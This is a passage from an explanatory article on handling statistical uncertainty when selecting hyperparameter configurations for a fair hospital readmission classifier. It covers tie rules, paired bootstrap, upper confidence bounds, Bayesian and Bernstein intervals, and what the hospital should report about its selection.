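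The result still depends on which patients are in which fold. *Uncertainty Matters* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2024) reports ten-fold cross-validation with 100 splits of the German credit data. The equal-opportunity results varied more from split to split than accuracy did. The hospital can reduce this variation by repeating the inner cross-validation with new splits. It should average the signed TPR differences over the repeats and take the absolute value only at the end, because averaging absolute gaps would reintroduce their upward bias.

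Ten repeats would increase the nested procedure from 405 fits to 4,005, and the benefit may be small. If changing the split alone moves the TPR difference by a standard deviation of 0.03, combining this with the sampling error of 0.086 gives a total of 0.091. Ten repeats would reduce that total only to 0.087, because every repeat uses the same 32 people. Smoothing and the double correction can't make up for having too few patients either.

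### Search fewer configurations

A smaller search has less selection optimism, but whether it improves the hospital's choice depends on which configurations the hospital drops. In the earlier example of 20 configurations, where one had a true gap of 0.04 and the rest 0.10, the full search picks the fairest about 8% of the time. A search of five that includes the fairest picks it about 31% of the time. But if the hospital drops 15 at random, it keeps the fairest a quarter of the time, so its overall chance of choosing it is still about 8%.

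The hospital therefore needs a reason from outside this dataset to exclude a configuration. For example, Tan and colleagues found that weight decay made little difference on most of their image datasets, so someone training a similar network could fix it at one value. A developer could also try two strengths of partial debiasing instead of ten.

### Treat similar gaps as tied

Statisticians often choose the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The hospital could similarly treat configurations as tied if their gaps are within one standard error of the smallest, then choose the most accurate of them.

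Consider configurations K, L and M, with accuracies of 0.84, 0.83 and 0.81 and measured gaps of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.05. If the standard error is 0.086, any gap up to about 0.14 is within one standard error of M's and counts as tied with it. L's gap is within that limit and K's is not, so the hospital chooses L, the more accurate of the two tied configurations. L is two percentage points more accurate than M, and M's apparent advantage in fairness could easily be noise.

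Configuration N, which flags no one, has to be excluded first. Its measured gap and estimated standard error are both zero, so no other configuration would tie with it and it would be chosen.

The rule's drawback is that it ignores some real differences. If two configurations have true gaps of 0.04 and 0.10 and their errors are independent, they will count as tied about 63% of the time. The choice then depends on accuracy, even though one configuration's true gap is more than twice the other's.

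Barrainkua and colleagues define a tie differently, using a *region of practical equivalence*. In their main experiments, two methods counted as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.01 in both accuracy and the equal-opportunity measure. This tolerance is based on how large a difference matters to the people using the model, so it doesn't change with the amount of data, whereas the standard error shrinks as the data grow. With 32 patients, a tolerance of 0.01 would almost never produce a tie, so the hospital would still be choosing between configurations based on noise.

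### Compare configurations on the same patients

Two configurations tested on the same patients usually make many of the same mistakes. These shared mistakes cancel in a direct comparison, so the difference between the two results can be less noisy than either result alone.

Suppose M catches three of group B's 32 returning patients whom L misses, and L catches one whom M misses. M's TPR in group B is therefore higher by 2/32, or about 0.06. Treating the two results as coming from different patients would give this difference a standard error of about 0.11. A paired calculation, which uses only the four patients on whom the configurations disagree, gives a standard error of 0.06.

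The evidence for M is still weak, because a three-to-one split among four patients often happens by chance. An exact test at the usual 5% level needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, which among 32 patients is a 19-percentage-point difference in TPR. Pairing helps, but the hospital could still detect only a very large improvement.

A *paired bootstrap* extends the comparison to the whole gap. The researcher resamples people, calculates both models' gaps on each resample, and records the difference. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) calculated intervals for equalised-odds differences by resampling separately within each combination of label and group. At the hospital, this would keep exactly 32 returning patients from group B in every resample, so group B's TPR could always be calculated.

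The bootstrap usually keeps the trained models fixed. *Fairness Theatre* states that its intervals cover uncertainty from the evaluation data but not from retraining. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) addresses both by training with five seeds and calculating a paired interval for each. It counts how many of the five intervals for the change in the demographic parity gap include zero, and treats a count near five as no detectable change. With one method of identifying ethnicity, the protected group contained only 59 documents, so even a count of five would be weak evidence that the gap had stayed the same.

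The sign of the gap also matters in a paired comparison. L and M may have equal absolute gaps even if L misses more patients in group B and M misses more in group A. The hospital should therefore compare each group's rates before it compares the gaps.

### Limit the upper bound

A fixed limit on the measured gap admits configurations that were merely lucky. The hospital could apply the limit to an upper confidence bound instead, so that a configuration passes only if the data rule out a larger gap. With a normal approximation, the one-sided 95% bound is

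upper bound = measured gap + 1.645 × standard error

For a measured TPR gap of 0.05, the upper confidence bound is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.086, or about 0.19, so the configuration fails a limit of 0.10. Its true gap may well be below 0.10, but 32 returning patients from group B are too few to establish that.

No useful configuration is likely to pass. Even a measured gap of zero would have a bound of about 0.14. For a measured gap of 0.05 to pass, the hospital would need about eight times as many patients, or 8,000 in total. Even then, a configuration with a true gap of 0.05 would pass only about half the time, because its measured gap would often be slightly above 0.05. Configuration N would pass easily, so this rule also needs a minimum TPR for each group.

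For the equalised-odds gap, the hospital calculates a bound for the gap in each rate and takes the larger. The FPR gap is easier to estimate because more patients stay well than return, so whether a configuration passes will usually depend on the TPR gap. In an outer training set, the difference in FPR has a standard error of about 0.04, so a measured FPR gap of 0.03 has a bound just under 0.10.

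Searching for a configuration that passes reintroduces selection optimism. A configuration whose gap is at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. With 20 such configurations and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by picking a single candidate on one part of the data and calculating its upper bound on the other. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found". The paper's main measure is demographic parity, but the same division of the data works for error rates.

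They allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval, which would raise the hospital's bound from 0.19 to 0.22. This is more cautious than an upper bound on an absolute gap needs to be, because the true difference can have only one sign. Dividing the data would have a larger effect. With half the returning patients in the test, the standard error would rise to 0.12 and the one-sided bound from 0.19 to 0.25.

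The search can also be adjusted for repeated use of the same data, which makes candidates look more likely to pass than they are. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) describes doubling the width of the confidence interval during the search. The doubling is a rule of thumb, and the guarantee still comes from the separate test. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) similarly separates search from testing when choosing hyperparameters, including the weight on a fairness term. The user sets the limits and an allowed chance of failure. If that chance is 10%, the chosen configuration will meet the limits at least 90% of the time across different calibration datasets.

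### Choose a method for the interval

The normal approximation is the simplest of the *asymptotic* methods, which become accurate as samples grow. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, derived intervals of this kind for ratios between groups, including ratios of TPRs. In the German credit data, they divided one origin group's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's and got 0.77. This is below the common limit of 0.80, but the 95% interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could have been on either side of the limit.

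Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, uses *Bernstein bounds*, which don't assume a normal distribution. For n people, the interval extends t on either side of the measured difference, and

t = [b + √(b² + 8nσ²L)] / 2n

For 95% confidence, L is ln 40, or about 3.69. If each error adds at most 1 to the loss, b is 2L/(3γ), where γ is the smaller group's share of the people counted. Each person's contribution to the difference, divided by their group's share, has variance σ². The interval widens when there are fewer people or one group is rarer.

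Ethayarajh tested the method on sentence pairs from ten genres, treating the genres as groups and disagreement between human annotators as the error. The 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with samples of only 100, so they are probably wider than necessary. With two equally common groups and the largest possible variance, the formula requires 11,903 examples to establish that a measured difference of five percentage points is real. That was 3.8 times the size of the largest dataset then available for the gender bias in question.

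Small groups cause a different problem for asymptotic intervals. Suppose a model catches all 8 of group B's returning patients in one inner fold. The normal formula gives the TPR a standard error of zero, and so does the bootstrap, because every resample contains only caught patients. A Bayesian interval avoids this false certainty. With a prior that treats all TPRs as equally likely, the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to nearly 1.

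The size-adaptive test by Ferrara and colleagues uses a Bayesian interval when a group is too small for the normal approximation, because the normal interval can then be too narrow. In one of their test sets from Adult, one group contained only two people. The normal and bootstrap intervals for the difference in positive-label rates both ran from −0.204 to −0.192, while the Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. For equal opportunity, the hospital would need the Bayesian interval even with all its data, because model P catches 28 of group B's returning patients and misses 12, and both counts are below the test's minimum of 30.

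These are the 95% intervals for model P's TPR in group A minus its TPR in group B, if all 280 returning patients count as independent:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −0.03 to 0.26 |
| Bernstein bound | −0.18 to 0.38 |

All three include both zero and gaps well above 0.10, so the hospital's conclusion would not depend on the method.

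The choice of hypothesis to test matters more. Ferrara and colleagues test whether the evidence is enough to reject a difference of zero. This protects a developer from accusations based on noise, but a model can pass because the group is small. If a model labels 90% of the population negative, their test cannot detect a disadvantage to a group with fewer than 35 members. Model P would pass at the hospital, although its true TPR gap could be above 0.20. An upper bound on the gap requires the developer to show that the gap is small, which is more appropriate when the hospital wants to claim that its model is fair.

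### Allow for overlapping training sets

The calculations so far treat the folds' results as independent, but the models in different folds share much of their training data. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the counts in each group's confusion matrix:

effective count = total count over all folds / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation between their results. A common approximation sets ρ to 1/K. With five outer folds, this divides every count by 1.8, so group B's 40 returning patients provide about as much information as 22 independent ones.

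Their method then adds one to each of the four counts and draws many plausible confusion matrices for each group. It calculates accuracy and the fairness measure from every draw. These values are used to estimate the probability that one method is better than another, or that the two are practically equivalent.

Barrainkua and colleagues checked these probabilities against 10,000 different ten-fold cross-validations of the German credit data. In one comparison, Donini and colleagues' training constraint was better than a linear classifier with adjusted thresholds in 83% of them, and worse in 2%. On a rare split that favoured the linear classifier, ordinary cross-validation would have wrongly chosen it without any warning. The Bayesian method gave the linear classifier a 10% or 17% probability of being better, depending on how it estimated ρ, and still ranked the training constraint first.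 With the usual approximation for ρ, the linear classifier came out slightly ahead.

On a small dataset, the better estimate of ρ requires ten extra ten-fold cross-validations on half the data. The check is good evidence that the method accounts for random variation in how the data are split. But all 10,000 cross-validations used the same 1,000 people, so the check doesn't test how well the probabilities would hold for new applicants.

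### Set the target below the limit

Training a model to meet a fairness target doesn't guarantee that it will do so on new people. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, use a nested bootstrap to estimate how far the result may stray:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data and split it into training and validation parts.
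2. Resample the training part and fit a model with the required fairness target.
3. Measure the model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then start again from step 1 with a new sample.

As written, step 1 can put copies of the same person in both parts, which would make a flexible model look better than it is. Dividing the people before resampling avoids this. The procedure also requires many model fits. With 100 outer and 20 inner resamples, the hospital would fit 2,000 models for one configuration, or 162,000 if it repeated its 81-fit search in every resample to include the uncertainty from selection.

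Using records of law students and COMPAS data, Panero and colleagues found that unfairness was centred close to the target, but some results exceeded it. They conclude that compliance is probabilistic and that a developer who has to meet a limit should aim below it. For example, if the hospital's realised gaps were normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of 0.03, it would have to aim for 0.05 to stay below 0.10 about 95% of the time. The necessary margin depends on the data and was wider for COMPAS than for the law students.

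Their measure was the share of a model's fit that came from the sensitive attributes, so these results don't show how much an equalised-odds gap would vary. No bootstrap method was best throughout. For the models' coefficients, a double bootstrap gave more accurate coverage than the ordinary bootstrap in linear regression, but less accurate coverage in logistic regression. Panero and colleagues also warn that a developer can't use intervals to decide how strict the target should be. Tightening the target until the sensitive attributes are no longer statistically significant doesn't work, because the intervals may shrink as fast as the effects.

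### Select on a steadier score

The search can optimise a score other than the gap. *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (Do, Nandi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that trains related models for different groups together. The paper uses simulated data and five-fold cross-validation to compare several scores for choosing the method's hyperparameters. Some scores ignore group membership, some average the groups' results, and some subtract the disparity between groups from that average.

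Choosing hyperparameters by the plain group average worked better than using either of the other two criteria. The average gives every group equal weight, so a search that neglects a small group is penalised as much as one that neglects a large group. It is also less noisy than a disparity, because the average of two independent rates has half the standard error of their difference. When group sizes differed greatly, the harmonic mean, which is lowered more by a poor result in one group, was more robust than the ordinary mean.

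Do and colleagues calculated these scores from the area under the curve (AUC) and the Brier score, the squared error of predicted probabilities. Both worked better than measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy. The study therefore doesn't show that choosing by a group average would produce more equal error rates than choosing by the equalised-odds gap. But it supports a reasonable alternative, in which the hospital chooses by the groups' average AUC and then checks the gap on the outer folds. However, a configuration with good scores in both groups can still have unequal error rates at the chosen threshold.

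A search can also favour models that change little when some training data are left out. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, add a penalty to the cross-validation error. The penalty is the average change in the model's losses when the developer leaves out the fold with the largest effect. They set the penalty's weight by nested cross-validation. On 13 datasets, this reduced prediction error by 4% on average for sparse linear models and decision trees, and made no difference for XGBoost. They did not test a fairness measure. A stable model can still be unfair, or useless because it flags no one.

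### Collect more outcomes

Sampling error falls only when the hospital observes more patients, and it can continue to compare models while it does so. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, give the example of a hospital with three readmission models. Their method uses one model for each new patient and scores the models by

accuracy − λ × gap − cost of using the model

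where λ is the weight on fairness. For each patient, it draws a plausible accuracy and gap for every model from what it has learned so far and uses the model with the best score. A model with few results has more variable draws, so it still gets chosen sometimes. As evidence accumulates, the method settles on the best model.

This takes longer when one group is small. The theoretical limit on the total loss from using worse models along the way includes a term proportional to λ/√π, where π is the smaller group's share of the population. With 20% of patients in group B, this term is 1.6 times as large as it would be with equal groups. For equalised odds, the hospital would also have to wait 30 days for each outcome before updating the gap. Meanwhile, some patients would get predictions from models that turn out to be worse, so the hospital should first exclude any model it already knows to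 be unsafe.

### What to report about the selection

If the hospital's chosen procedure has a pooled outer TPR gap of 0.05, it should add that the one-sided 95% bound is about 0.18. Readers also need to know how the hospital made the choice:

- the definition of the gap
- the number of people in each group with each true label, overall and in a typical fold
- the selection rule, including any tie tolerance, limit or minimum TPR
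- the number of configurations compared, including those from earlier searches on the same data
- the outer gaps with their signs, their confidence intervals and the method used to calculate them
- each group's TPR and FPR
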